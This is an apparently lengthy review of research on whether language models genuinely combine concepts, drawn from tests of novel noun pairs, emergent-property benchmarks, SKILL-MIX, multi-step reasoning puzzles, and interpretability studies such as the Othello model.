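| New or rare phrase | No answer, or a poor one | Good if a close neighbour exists | On topic but vague | Good even without a close neighbour |
| Emergent or cancelled properties | Only those the text reports | Those of the neighbour, right or wrong | Properties linked to a single part | Those that follow from the parts together |
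| Swapped parts | Right only if the text covers both orders | Right only if both orders have suitable neighbours | Much the same answer both ways | Changes when the meaning does |
| Changed internal state | No state for the new phrase to change | Answer depends on the neighbour's state | Each part affects the answer separately | Changing the combined state changes the answer |
| Further inferences | Only those in the text | Those that hold for the neighbour | Loosely related remarks | Those that hold for the new thing |

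Recall is the easiest rival explanation to rule out if researchers can search the training text or invent the words. Loose association is a more plausible explanation than it may seem, because people use it too. Coil and Shwartz recount that Connell and Lynott gave people 27 new noun pairs. People decided quickly whether a pair made sense, apparently by how closely related the two topics were, and took longer to work out what it might mean. So a model's judgement that a phrase makes sense is weak evidence that the model has formed a concept.

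Analogy is the hardest to separate from combination because the two overlap. Another program, by Dhar and van der Plas, rated "glass canoe" as plausible because it is similar to "glass boat", without describing what a glass canoe would be like. A person imagining a chocolate crocodile may also start from a chocolate bunny, but if they take only the idea of chocolate in the shape of an animal and fill in the details from crocodiles, that is a form of combination. The rival explanation is that the model copies the bunny's properties without adjusting them, in which case it might predict that shops sell chocolate crocodiles mainly at Easter. Experimenters can distinguish the two by choosing phrases for which copying from the closest familiar example gives the wrong answer. For example, a model could infer from the bunny that a chocolate frying pan is a nice present, but not that it would melt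 on the stove.

### Which claims a pass would count against

The training and output claims would survive any of these results.

The novelty claim is the most vulnerable to this evidence. If a model names an emergent property of a combination that its training text neither contains nor describes, it has done more than rearrange phrases. A defender of the claim could reply that the model has only rearranged something more abstract, such as the general fact that removing a skin reveals what is underneath. But that makes the claim much weaker, because much of human concept combination also works this way.

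The mechanism claim depends mainly on the fourth condition. Good answers to new phrases, correct swaps and sound inferences all make surface patterns a less likely explanation, but a large enough set of word patterns might still reproduce them on any particular list. The mechanism claim would be much harder to defend if researchers could change the model's answers about a combination's colour, uses and price by changing a single internal state for that combination.

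Anyone who thinks that meaning requires grounding could still hold the meaning claim, but a critic who infers it from the mechanism claim could no longer use that argument.

A model's poor answers to one set of phrases also do not prove that it is unable to combine concepts. In Hampton's study of impossible objects, some people settled for a surface resemblance or a pun, such as answering "a skate" when asked for a fish that is also a vehicle. They presumably could combine concepts but did not make the effort.

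## Tests with new phrases

Researchers were testing language models on new phrases by 2022, and the tasks have since become harder. The earlier tasks involved working out what a new pair of nouns means. Later ones involved deciding whether a changed thing still belongs to its category, and which properties appear or disappear when two concepts combine.

### What a new pair of nouns means

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3 in 2022 on the 38 noun pairs, such as "stew skillet", that Levin and colleagues had given to people. They presented each pair in three formats and at four temperatures, which produced 456 interpretations. They sorted these by the relation each gave between the two nouns, such as purpose or location, without knowing the format or temperature. Then they compared how often GPT-3 and people used each kind of relation for pairs of artefacts, pairs of natural kinds and mixed pairs.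 The correlation was high in every setting and reached 0.93 at best.

This comparison measures overall tendencies, so the result could be high even if GPT-3 misinterpreted some individual pairs. GPT-3 might also have been trained on Levin and colleagues' data, so Li and colleagues made up a second set of pairs that shared no words with the first. GPT-3 behaved in much the same way. But both sets used ordinary words. The word "skillet" mostly appears in texts about cooking, so a model could predict that a stew skillet is for cooking stew without classifying it as an artefact.

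Their test with nonsense words removes this help. When GPT-3 interpreted compounds such as "gmtomflxri putrlv" from definitions of the two words, the correlation between its answers and people's fell to 0.105. About a third of its answers were unusable even at the temperature that gave the fewest failures. In roughly 30% of the unusable answers, GPT-3 had reversed the nouns, for instance by describing a banana table as a kind of banana.

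Li and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 may have relied on what it had learned about particular words instead of reasoning about general categories. This is plausible, but the fall from 0.93 to 0.105 probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers compared GPT-3's answers about nonsense words with people's answers about Levin's real words, so nobody knows how well people would have done on the nonsense words.

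In 2023, Coil and Shwartz tested GPT-3 on rare pairs of real words. They collected noun pairs that were rare in or absent from C4, a large public collection of web text, and kept the 105 that they could interpret themselves, such as "chocolate crocodile". They gave GPT-3 ten common pairs with paraphrases, then asked it to paraphrase a rare one. Crowd workers accepted 84% of GPT-3's paraphrases, compared with 73% of those written by people. On common pairs, GPT-3 had scored 96%.

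These figures don't show that GPT-3 was better than people at combining concepts. The people who wrote paraphrases earned 12 cents per pair, so they had a reason to hurry. Coil and Shwartz also found that the judges rejected a fair number of reasonable human answers.

They then tested whether GPT-3 was repeating its training text. OpenAI has not released that text, so they searched C4 for every sequence of three, four or five words in GPT-3's answers. Between 34% and 94% of the sequences appeared there, depending on their length and on the set of pairs. A match does not necessarily show copying, because a sequence such as "that is used" could appear in almost any definition.

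Comparing correct and incorrect answers is more informative. For common pairs, sequences from correct answers were more likely to appear in C4 than sequences from incorrect ones. For rare pairs, they were less likely to. In one answer, GPT-3 described a chocolate crocodile as "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", which is a fair definition of a crocodile but doesn't account for the word "chocolate".

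The effect was small, however. For common pairs, 97% of the sequences that appeared in C4 came from correct answers, while 96% of all answers were correct. For rare pairs, the figures were 80% and 84%. Coil and Shwartz still conclude that much of GPT-3's success comes from copying definitions or parts of them. Their results for rare pairs don't support this well, because correct answers overlapped less with the web than incorrect ones did.

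### Whether a fake reef is still a reef

Paraphrasing "chocolate crocodile" mainly requires finding the right relation between two nouns. Deciding whether a chocolate crocodile is still a crocodile also requires knowledge of which properties a crocodile must have. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) tested models on such decisions about adjective-noun phrases. A yellow flower is a flower and a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill, but people usually say that a fake watch is still a watch. Song and colleagues illustrate the task with the question "Is a fake reef still a reef?"

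The main test had 798 adjective-noun pairs, of which 180 never occur in C4. People had already rated each pair on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes", and the models used the same scale. Almost all the models did as well on the unseen pairs as on the common ones. This is good evidence that they weren't just recalling statements about particular pairs.

It is weaker evidence that the models combined the adjective with the noun. Six of the twelve adjectives usually leave a thing in its category, while the other six, which include "fake", often don't. Ross and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the noun and answers "Definitely yes" for the first six adjectives and "Unsure" for the others. Only one model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, beat this rule when they counted an answer as correct if it was within one standard deviation of people's average.

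They also used a stricter measure, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the five answers with the distribution of people's ratings. A value of 0 means the two are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. Llama 3 70B had the best average, 0.17. Its score was below 0.25, the researchers' cut-off for a reasonably human-like result, on 75% of the pairs.

But going by the figures Ross and colleagues report, another rule that ignores the noun would do about as well. For the first six adjectives, always answering "Definitely yes" gives an average of 0.12. For the other six, where people often disagree, giving all five answers equal probability gives 0.20. The average across all twelve is about 0.16, so a model could get close to the best result just by knowing what each adjective usually does.

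The most revealing pairs are those whose noun changes the adjective's usual effect. For "homemade cat", people's ratings were spread evenly from "Definitely not" to "Probably yes", presumably because many imagined a toy. Nearly all the models mostly favoured "Definitely yes".

Two further experiments test combination better. In one, the models read a short description before answering. Each of the 28 adjective-noun pairs had two descriptions that led people to opposite answers. For example, a fake crowd of paid actors might count as a crowd, while one of painted dummies probably wouldn't. A rule that uses only the adjective would give the same answer both times, but three of the larger models did about as well as people. However, only six of the pairs were absent from C4. The descriptions also supply much of what the model would otherwise have to work out by combining the concepts, such as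 what the fake crowd consists of.

In the other experiment, Llama 3 70B wrote twelve short stories about each pair and then rated the pair in the context of each story. In one story about a fake crowd, a company hires people to queue outside a shop for a new video game, and the model rated this as definitely a crowd. In another, the organisers of a Christmas market put up mannequins in winter coats, and the model rated this as probably not a crowd. For "homemade cat", it wrote about knitted and cardboard cats, and the difference between its ratings and people's fell from 1.00 to 0.33.

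This resembles what Hampton's participants did when they imagined scenarios for strange combinations, and it is probably the study's best evidence of combination. The model could sometimes work out what an unusual thing would be like by writing about it first, but not reliably. Across all 798 pairs, this method produced human-like results for only 61%, compared with 75% for the direct ratings.

### Scoring emergent and cancelled properties

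Combining concepts can change more than category membership. The most detailed test of these other changes is *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, by Song and colleagues. Each of its 12,315 items pairs a phrase with a property and labels the property as inherited (8,201 items), emergent (2,501) or cancelled (1,613). On average, the phrases are rarer than expected by chance.

To find phrases, Song and colleagues searched books, news, Wikipedia and Reddit for comparisons such as "our economy will be as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". They used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to extract properties and select those that seemed emergent. To find cancelled properties, they started with properties of the noun alone and had the model select those the phrase lacked. People then checked the labels.

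There were three tasks:

1. Name a property of a given phrase. One version asks for an emergent property and another for a cancelled one.
2. Invent a phrase from a noun and an emergent property. For "apple" and "rare", a good answer is "blue apple".
3. Decide whether a given property of a phrase is inherited, emergent, cancelled or unrelated.

The first two tasks have many possible answers, so Song and colleagues needed a way to score them. A judge, usually GPT-4o, rates how strongly the phrase and each of its two parts have the property. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings are called *relevance*. The *emergence score* is the phrase's relevance minus the higher of its parts' relevance, or zero if the result is negative:

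emergence = max(0, relevance of phrase − higher relevance of the two parts)

The *cancellation score* reverses the subtraction:

cancellation = max(0, higher relevance of the two parts − relevance of phrase)

Suppose the noun is "apple" and the property is "rare". With invented ratings, three possible answers would get these scores:

| Phrase | "apple" alone | Other word alone | Whole phrase | Emergence |
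|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue apple | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| endangered apple | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| overripe apple | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |

Apples and blue things are both common, but blue apples are rare, so "blue apple" scores well. "Endangered apple" doesn't, because although an endangered apple is just as rare, the word "endangered" already suggests rarity. "Overripe apple" doesn't either, because overripe apples aren't rare. If combining concepts only averaged their properties, every phrase would score zero.

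### What the models could and couldn't do

Multiplied by 100, the average scores were as follows. The reference answers are the ones already in the dataset.

| | Naming an emergent property | Naming a cancelled property | Inventing a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
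| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| People | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Reference answers | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

People did better than every model at naming emergent properties and at inventing phrases. On cancelled properties, three of the six models did better than people, and o1 nearly matched the reference answers.

The high scores on cancelled properties may partly reflect a shortcut. A model can name something that a rotten apple has lost by giving an opposite of "rotten", such as "fresh", without working out much about the apple. Song and colleagues left out the task of inventing phrases with a cancelled property because they thought a similar trick would make it too easy. For example, a model could cancel a banana's yellowness by writing "brown banana".

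The judge's separate ratings help to explain the low scores for inventing phrases:

| | Whole phrase | Higher of the two parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| People | 72.5 | 36.4 |
| Reference answers | 87.2 | 27.5 |

The phrases that GPT-4o and o1 invented had the requested property about as strongly as people's did. The main difference is that the models more often chose a word that already suggested the property. Their instructions warned against this, giving "burned banknote" as a bad answer for "useless" because burned things are generally useless. People chose such words less often, even though the question on their answer sheets didn't repeat that condition.

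Loose association would lead a model to choose words closely linked to the requested property, so this result gives some support to critics who suspect that models work that way. But it doesn't show that the models failed to understand their own phrases. "Burned banknote" is a sensible phrase for a useless banknote. Obvious answers score lower, so the score measures the ability to avoid obvious words as well as the ability to combine concepts.

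GPT-4o did somewhat better when it was prompted differently. When Song and colleagues told it to reason step by step, its score for inventing phrases rose from 20.4 to 23.1. They also tried a procedure based on *spreading activation*, a psychological theory that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to think of. The program collects concepts related to the words in the task, either from the model or from a database called ConceptNet, and the model removes the irrelevant ones. After up to five rounds, the model answers using the remaining concepts. With ConceptNet, this procedure raised GPT-4o's score to 26.9 for inventing phrases and from 55.5 to 63.3 for cancelled properties. It still scored well below people at inventing phrases.

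In the third task, GPT-4o chose the right label for only 56% of properties, while trained raters voting in groups of three were right 81% of the time. GPT-4o overused the emergent label, recognising 90% of the emergent properties but also calling 60% of the inherited ones emergent. It was better at judging whether the phrase had the property at all, and was right 83% of the time. Knowing what a peeled apple is like is evidently a different skill from knowing where each of its properties comes from, and the first matters more for whether a model can combine concepts.

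### How reliable the comparison is

The human scores come from only five students. Between one and three of them answered each test sheet, and Song and colleagues report the best result, which favours the students because the models' scores are averages over three runs. When the researchers instead took the best of a model's five answers to each question, which favours the models, o1 scored 49.7 for inventing phrases and GPT-4o scored 38.9, both above the students' 38.0. It is therefore unclear whether o1 was worse than people in general at inventing phrases. The gap between GPT-4o's average score and the students' score is much larger than o1's.

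GPT-4o also judged all the answers, including its own. Song and colleagues compared its ratings with people's on 300 combinations of a concept and a property, and found a correlation of 0.85. When people judged answers to a sample of 30 questions, GPT-4o again scored 20.4 for inventing phrases, compared with 39.0 for the students and 57.6 for the reference answers, so bias in GPT-4o's judging doesn't explain that gap. But the human judges did not rate o1's answers, so o1's lead over people on cancelled properties depends entirely on GPT-4o's ratings.

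The reference answers' score of 59.9 is not a neutral estimate of the best possible score, because GPT-4o-mini helped to select the answers and is closely related to the judge. The two models may share a bias in which properties they label emergent. Human checks reduce this risk, but the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement on the candidates for emergent properties was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

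The rarity of the phrases doesn't fully rule out recall either. The sentence about the economy contains both "apple on a toothpick" and "unstable", and it comes from the kind of public text that companies use for training. A model that had memorized it would have the answer. Recall would raise the models' scores for emergent properties, so it can't explain why those scores were below people's, but a high score on these items would need a further check.

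The newest model tested in these four studies is the December 2024 version of o1, so their scores don't show how current models compare with people. At inventing phrases, o1 had already closed about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and the students.

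## Tests that combine many skills or steps

Even a rare phrase may have appeared in a model's training text, but researchers can ask for combinations of more parts, which are less likely to have appeared there. There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills from a list of 100, and adding one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion possible requests. If a model can meet more of these requests than there are examples in its training text, some of the combinations it produces must be new, contrary to the novelty claim.

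The number alone doesn't settle the matter, because a large training text has more than 7.5 billion sentences. The argument also requires an estimate of how often people write passages that combine five given skills.

### A test made of random combinations

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *SKILL-MIX*, turned this idea into a test. They chose 101 skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor, spatial reasoning and the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from a question), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping. Each request combines one randomly chosen topic with *k* randomly chosen skills. For instance, a model might have to write at most two sentences about sewing that illustrate a metaphor, a red herring and *modus ponens* (the form of argument "if P then Q; P; so Q"). The request defines each skill and gives an example, and the model can then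 revise its first answer.

Another model, usually GPT-4, grades the text. It gives up to *k* + 3 points: one for each skill, one for staying on the topic, one for making sense, and one for using no more than *k* − 1 sentences. Each tested model wrote three texts for each of 100 requests, and Yu and colleagues counted a request as met if at least one of the three got full marks.

One request asked GPT-4 for three sentences about duelling that used four skills: metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and the statistical syllogism, which argues from what is usually true to a particular case. GPT-4 wrote a boast by a duellist who calls the fight "this dance with steel" and says he is as sure to win as an object is to fall. He infers that he is nimble because most duellists of his reputation are, and says only an uneven battlefield could defeat him. The text was one sentence too long, but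 GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check it. The researchers tried some four-skill requests themselves and took an average of more than seven minutes per request.

These are the shares of requests that earned full marks, with GPT-4 as the grader:

| Number of skills | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, no point for a skill named in the text | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
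| GPT-4, same rule, without common skills | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The third row leaves out 17 skills that appear in at least 5% of ordinary passages. Yu and colleagues use this row to estimate how many of GPT-4's combinations were new.

### How many of the combinations were new

OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text, so Yu and colleagues used RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. They took random passages of three sentences and had GPT-4 judge whether each contained a given skill or topic. From these judgements they estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%. RedPajama has fewer than 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the expected number of passages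 with a particular set of five skills and a particular topic is at most

0.0144<sup>5</sup> × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

At most about 7% of the possible combinations appear in the collection, and GPT-4 met 12% of the requests. Even if it succeeded on every combination that appears there, at least five of every twelve successes used new combinations. With six skills, the expected number falls to 0.001 and GPT-4 met 8% of the requests, so nearly all of its successes would involve new combinations. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 went beyond the behaviour of a "stochastic parrot".

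The result for five skills has little margin for error. If GPT-4 was trained on twice as much text as RedPajama contains, the 7% becomes 14% and the argument fails. The passages had three sentences, but an answer with five skills may have four. If each skill is a third more common in four sentences than in three, the estimate rises from 7% to about 30%. The skills are also probably not fully independent, since a heated political debate may contain several fallacies at once. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills.

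The result for six skills is much less sensitive to these problems and would hold even if GPT-4's training text were fifty times as large as RedPajama. However, it depends on very few successes. If the researchers got the 8% by filtering their original 100 requests, as their description suggests, only about 32 requests were left, and GPT-4 met two or three of them. The calculation is good evidence that GPT-4 could sometimes produce new combinations of six skills, but the percentage is very uncertain.

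### Why a lower loss could bring new combinations

A few months earlier, Arora and Goyal, who both also worked on Skill-Mix, had argued in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) that models should acquire this ability as they grow. They imagine a huge diagram with skills on one side and short texts on the other, and lines connecting each text to the skills a reader needs to understand it.

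Arora and Goyal use a well-known sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd as an example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to interpret a pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councillors and demonstrators. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 when predicting who feared violence, while a reader who is certain and right has a loss of zero. Arora and Goyal call the difference *excess* loss, which is the loss beyond the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. According to a formula researchers have fitted to real models, ten times as many weights and ten times as much training text cut the excess loss roughly in half.

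They then connect this loss to skills:

1. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of texts. The theory makes no assumption about which ones.
2. Each text needs several skills, drawn at random. To make the model bad at a large share of all skills, the misunderstood texts would each have to need several of those skills at once, and random mixing makes such texts uncommon.
3. So the model must be reasonably good at most skills, whichever texts it misunderstands.
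4. To cover pairs of skills, join the texts at random, two at a time. If a joined text counts as misunderstood when the model gets either half wrong, up to 20% are now misunderstood.
5. If a larger model halves the excess loss, the figure falls back to 10%. The guarantee that the smaller model had for single skills then applies to the larger model for pairs.

Each tenfold increase in scale therefore doubles the number of skills per combination that the guarantee covers. In the paper's example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at most of 10,000 individual skills, and one trained on 10 trillion tokens is equally good at most combinations of eight of those skills. There are more than 10<sup>27</sup> such combinations, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

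The theory has several assumptions:

- Understanding a text requires a fixed number of skills, drawn independently from one underlying list.
- There are far more texts than skills.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text, and its loss on them closely tracks its excess loss on next-token prediction.
- Excess loss keeps falling with scale according to the fitted formula.
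- The test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts.

The fourth assumption matters most for the novelty claim. The formula describes loss on text that models have not seen, so the theory assumes that models can predict new text, and its conclusions about skills follow from that. It doesn't explain how a network learns to make these predictions. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a model may fail to learn many skills and combinations.

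The proof also uses a weak sense of "combine". When Arora and Goyal join two texts, they keep each text's questions and add none about how the texts relate, so a model could answer every question by treating the texts separately. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect competence with many skills in one passage, but no reason to expect the kind of interaction in which "peeled" changes the colour implied by "apple".

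### Teaching small models to combine skills

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested whether a small model could learn from examples to combine skills. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, which had done badly on Skill-Mix, on 13,957 short texts by GPT-4 that had earned full marks. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, such as metaphor. The researchers then tested the model on 48 other skills, including logic, everyday physics and reasoning about other people's minds. The fine-tuning texts had included these skills only one at a time.

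| Fine-tuning | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Texts with one skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Texts with one or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Texts with one, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

In the control, shown in the second row, fine-tuning on single skills made the model much better at using each one, but its score for three skills hardly changed. So most of the rise from 4% to 37% came from practice with combinations, even though the practice used different skills from the test. The model also improved at combining four skills, which it had never practised. Mistral 7B, a smaller model from another company, reached 26% for four held-out skills and 13% for five.

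Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to combine skills. Their conclusion goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers combinations only up to the number of skills in a single training text. It also contrasts with the experiment on invented string functions, where a model learned to combine functions from rewards but not from fine-tuning on worked solutions.

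However, the fine-tuned models may have learned something narrower, such as how GPT-4 fits several rhetorical devices into a few sentences. Their results also don't establish novelty by the earlier calculation, because Zhao and colleagues estimate that 11% of five-skill combinations would already appear in a training text of two trillion tokens, the size reported for Llama 2. With common skills removed, the model scored only 5% on five held-out skills, even after the researchers added about 1,000 texts with four skills to its training.

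### Objections to counting combinations

A model that grades texts may give higher grades to its own writing or to that of a model trained on it. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4's grades with those of five language researchers on five texts. GPT-4's grades were about as far from the researchers' average as a typical researcher's were. Zhao and colleagues regraded some of their results with Claude 3 Opus, from a different company. On requests for three skills drawn from the full set, the score rose after fine-tuning from 2% to 33% when GPT-4 graded, and from 7% to 57% when Claude graded. Favouritism therefore doesn't explain the improvement. A bigger concern is that the human graders gave the point for making sense less often than the model graders, which usually gave it to more than 90% of the texts.

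Skill-Mix also names the skills in its requests, so it doesn't test whether a model can work out which skills a problem needs, as people must when they solve real problems. This also let a model write that a listener "discerned it as a red herring" instead of showing one. Refusing points for this lowered GPT-4's score for five skills from 36% to 24%. Naming the skills makes the test easier, but the model still has to combine them by finding a situation in which they all fit.

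Many of the texts put the skills side by side without connecting them. One example in the paper, modelled on a real GPT-4 answer, compares needles to musical keys and stitches to the notes of a symphony, followed by a question about whether the reader has noticed that an early bird sounds like Mozart. The bird counts as a red herring, but it has nothing to do with sewing or the rest of the text. The duellist is a better example of combination, because the physics and the syllogism both support his boast and the bias explains why he makes it. But the rubric gives no points for such connections and, unlike Song and colleagues' score, doesn't measure emergent properties. A high score shows that a model can include several skills in a sensible text, which is weaker evidence than a well-chosen new phrase.

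Describing a combination as "absent from the training text" is a much weaker claim than it sounds, because the model may still have seen something similar. By Yu and colleagues' estimates, RedPajama could contain about 30 passages with any given five skills if the topic is ignored, and about five with any four of those skills on the right topic. A critic could say that the model adapts one of these passages to the new request. The model could also adapt the examples in the request. The request illustrates the fallacy of ignoring exceptions to a rule with the argument that surgeons are criminals because they cut people with knives. One five-skill text that GPT-4 wrote about the Ottoman Empire includes a question about whether "all men who wield knives" are criminals. Similar passages are much scarcer for six skills, since fewer than half of the possible sets of six would appear in RedPajama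 even if the topic is ignored. Adapting a passage also often requires combining concepts, as when someone imagines a chocolate crocodile by adapting the idea of a chocolate bunny.

### When multiplication gets longer

The main evidence against the ability to combine comes from tasks with exact answers. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on three tasks that require several steps: multiplication, a logic puzzle about which owners, pets and other attributes belong to which houses, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers.

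They represented each solution as a diagram of intermediate results. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. Larger problems use the same few operations, but their diagrams are wider, deeper or both.

GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. Too little training on these tasks might explain this, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 lists and 41,000 puzzles. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but did badly on larger ones. Fine-tuning on written-out steps gave the same pattern. Networks sometimes learn a general rule long after they have fitted their training examples, so the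 researchers also trained for much longer on multiplication, but the pattern did not change.

Dziri and colleagues argue that the models succeeded by matching pieces of computations they had seen. They give three kinds of evidence:

- When a fine-tuned model solved a problem correctly, the partial computations it needed had appeared in training more often than when it failed.
- For multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the written steps.
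- Models often got parts of a wrong answer right where a shortcut was available. The last digit of a product, for instance, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

Together these results make matching a plausible explanation, but none is decisive. The first is only a correlation, and frequent pieces may also be easier to compute. The second shows that the written steps did not fully determine the answer. The model may have remembered some products, or computed the answer in a way that its steps didn't describe.

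They also give a mathematical version of the objection that small errors build up, and suggest that this makes such models unsuited to long computations. But the argument applies to any solver that makes occasional mistakes, including a person who understands multiplication perfectly. It also doesn't explain the results for fine-tuned GPT-3. If accumulating errors were the only cause, a model that solves 99% of problems at one size should still solve about 98% of problems with twice as many steps. The abrupt fall in accuracy beyond the sizes it had practised suggests that what the model had learned did not extend to larger diagrams.

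### Puzzles with hundreds of moves

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested several reasoning models, which work through problems in steps as o1 does, on puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 255 for eight. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, taking people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

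Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the related non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, even when both kinds could use the same number of tokens. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although they were far below their limit. Giving the models the method for solving the puzzle did not help. The researchers conclude that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

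Critics objected to the design of the tests. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the starting positions had no solution, so models could only fail on them. This is a serious flaw, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which can always be solved. The same paper reports that accuracy on that puzzle fell sharply beyond about eight disks, with models breaking the rules or returning to earlier positions.

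*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models could produce the method but could not write out so many moves. When asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models reportedly did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. A complete list would have 32,767 moves, and the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed leave fewer than two tokens per move, which makes writing out the list practically impossible. But with eight disks the limit allows about 250 tokens per move, so it can't explain failures there.

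The program is also weak evidence of reasoning. The comment calls its test preliminary and gives no exact scores. Programming courses often use the Tower of Hanoi to teach recursion, so a model may have memorized the program. An unfamiliar puzzle that an equally short program could solve would be a better test.

### Limits of length and limits of combination

A model can fail at a long task because it makes occasional slips, or because it cannot put the parts together. These two causes produce different patterns of errors.

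In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model has the same chance of making a mistake on every move, each extra disk roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle. A model that solves half of the puzzles with six disks would solve about 25% with seven, 6% with eight and less than 1% with nine. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model's ability to choose a single move hasn't changed. Supplying the method made no difference, which also suggests that the problem was carrying out the moves rather than discovering how to solve the puzzle. The drop in reasoning tokens is harder to explain by accumulated mistakes, since a model that keeps trying should use more tokens on longer puzzles.

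Other failures clearly involve more than length. The comment on Apple's paper notes that models could make over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi while failing at planning problems with shorter solutions. It attributes the difference to the number of options at each step. The next move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to determine, while other puzzles require a search. The models' familiarity with the puzzle may also contribute. Slips alone also don't explain why fine-tuned GPT-3 failed abruptly on larger multiplications.

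Skill-Mix shows that GPT-4 has trouble combining more than a few skills, even in texts of a few sentences. GPT-4 scored 94% with two skills but 36% with five. If the only difficulty were that each skill had its own small chance of going wrong, the score for five would have been about 86%, so using the skills together became much harder as their number grew.

These results are compatible with a model that produces some new combinations, so the six-skill result counts against the novelty claim even though GPT-4 failed most of the time. Long multiplication repeats familiar operations, so failing at it is weak evidence about whether a model can join unfamiliar ideas in a short text. Such failures are more relevant to the mechanism claim. If models multiply by matching remembered fragments, at least some of what looks like reasoning is pattern matching.

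All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to 2026 systems. It is also still unclear how they reached their correct answers. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the internal activity of the models they tested, so they inferred matching from the answers and the written steps.

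## What happens inside a model when it combines concepts

A model's answers rarely show whether it relied on word patterns or on an internal state. Researchers with access to the network can test this more directly. They look for a *feature*, a direction or pattern of activity that represents something recognisable, such as a place or a rhyme. Then they change the feature while the model runs, keeping the prompt the same. If the model completes "The capital of Texas is" by using an internal state for Texas, replacing that state with one for California should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The words of the prompt can't explain this change, because they stayed the same.

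Researchers often look for a feature with a *probe*, a small program that they train to read some fact from the network's activity. The network may not use that information, so a change in its answer when researchers alter the feature is more important evidence.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

The first clear case came from a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose. The input didn't include the board, the disc colours or the rules, and nothing in it showed which squares were neighbours.

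After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on test games it had never seen.

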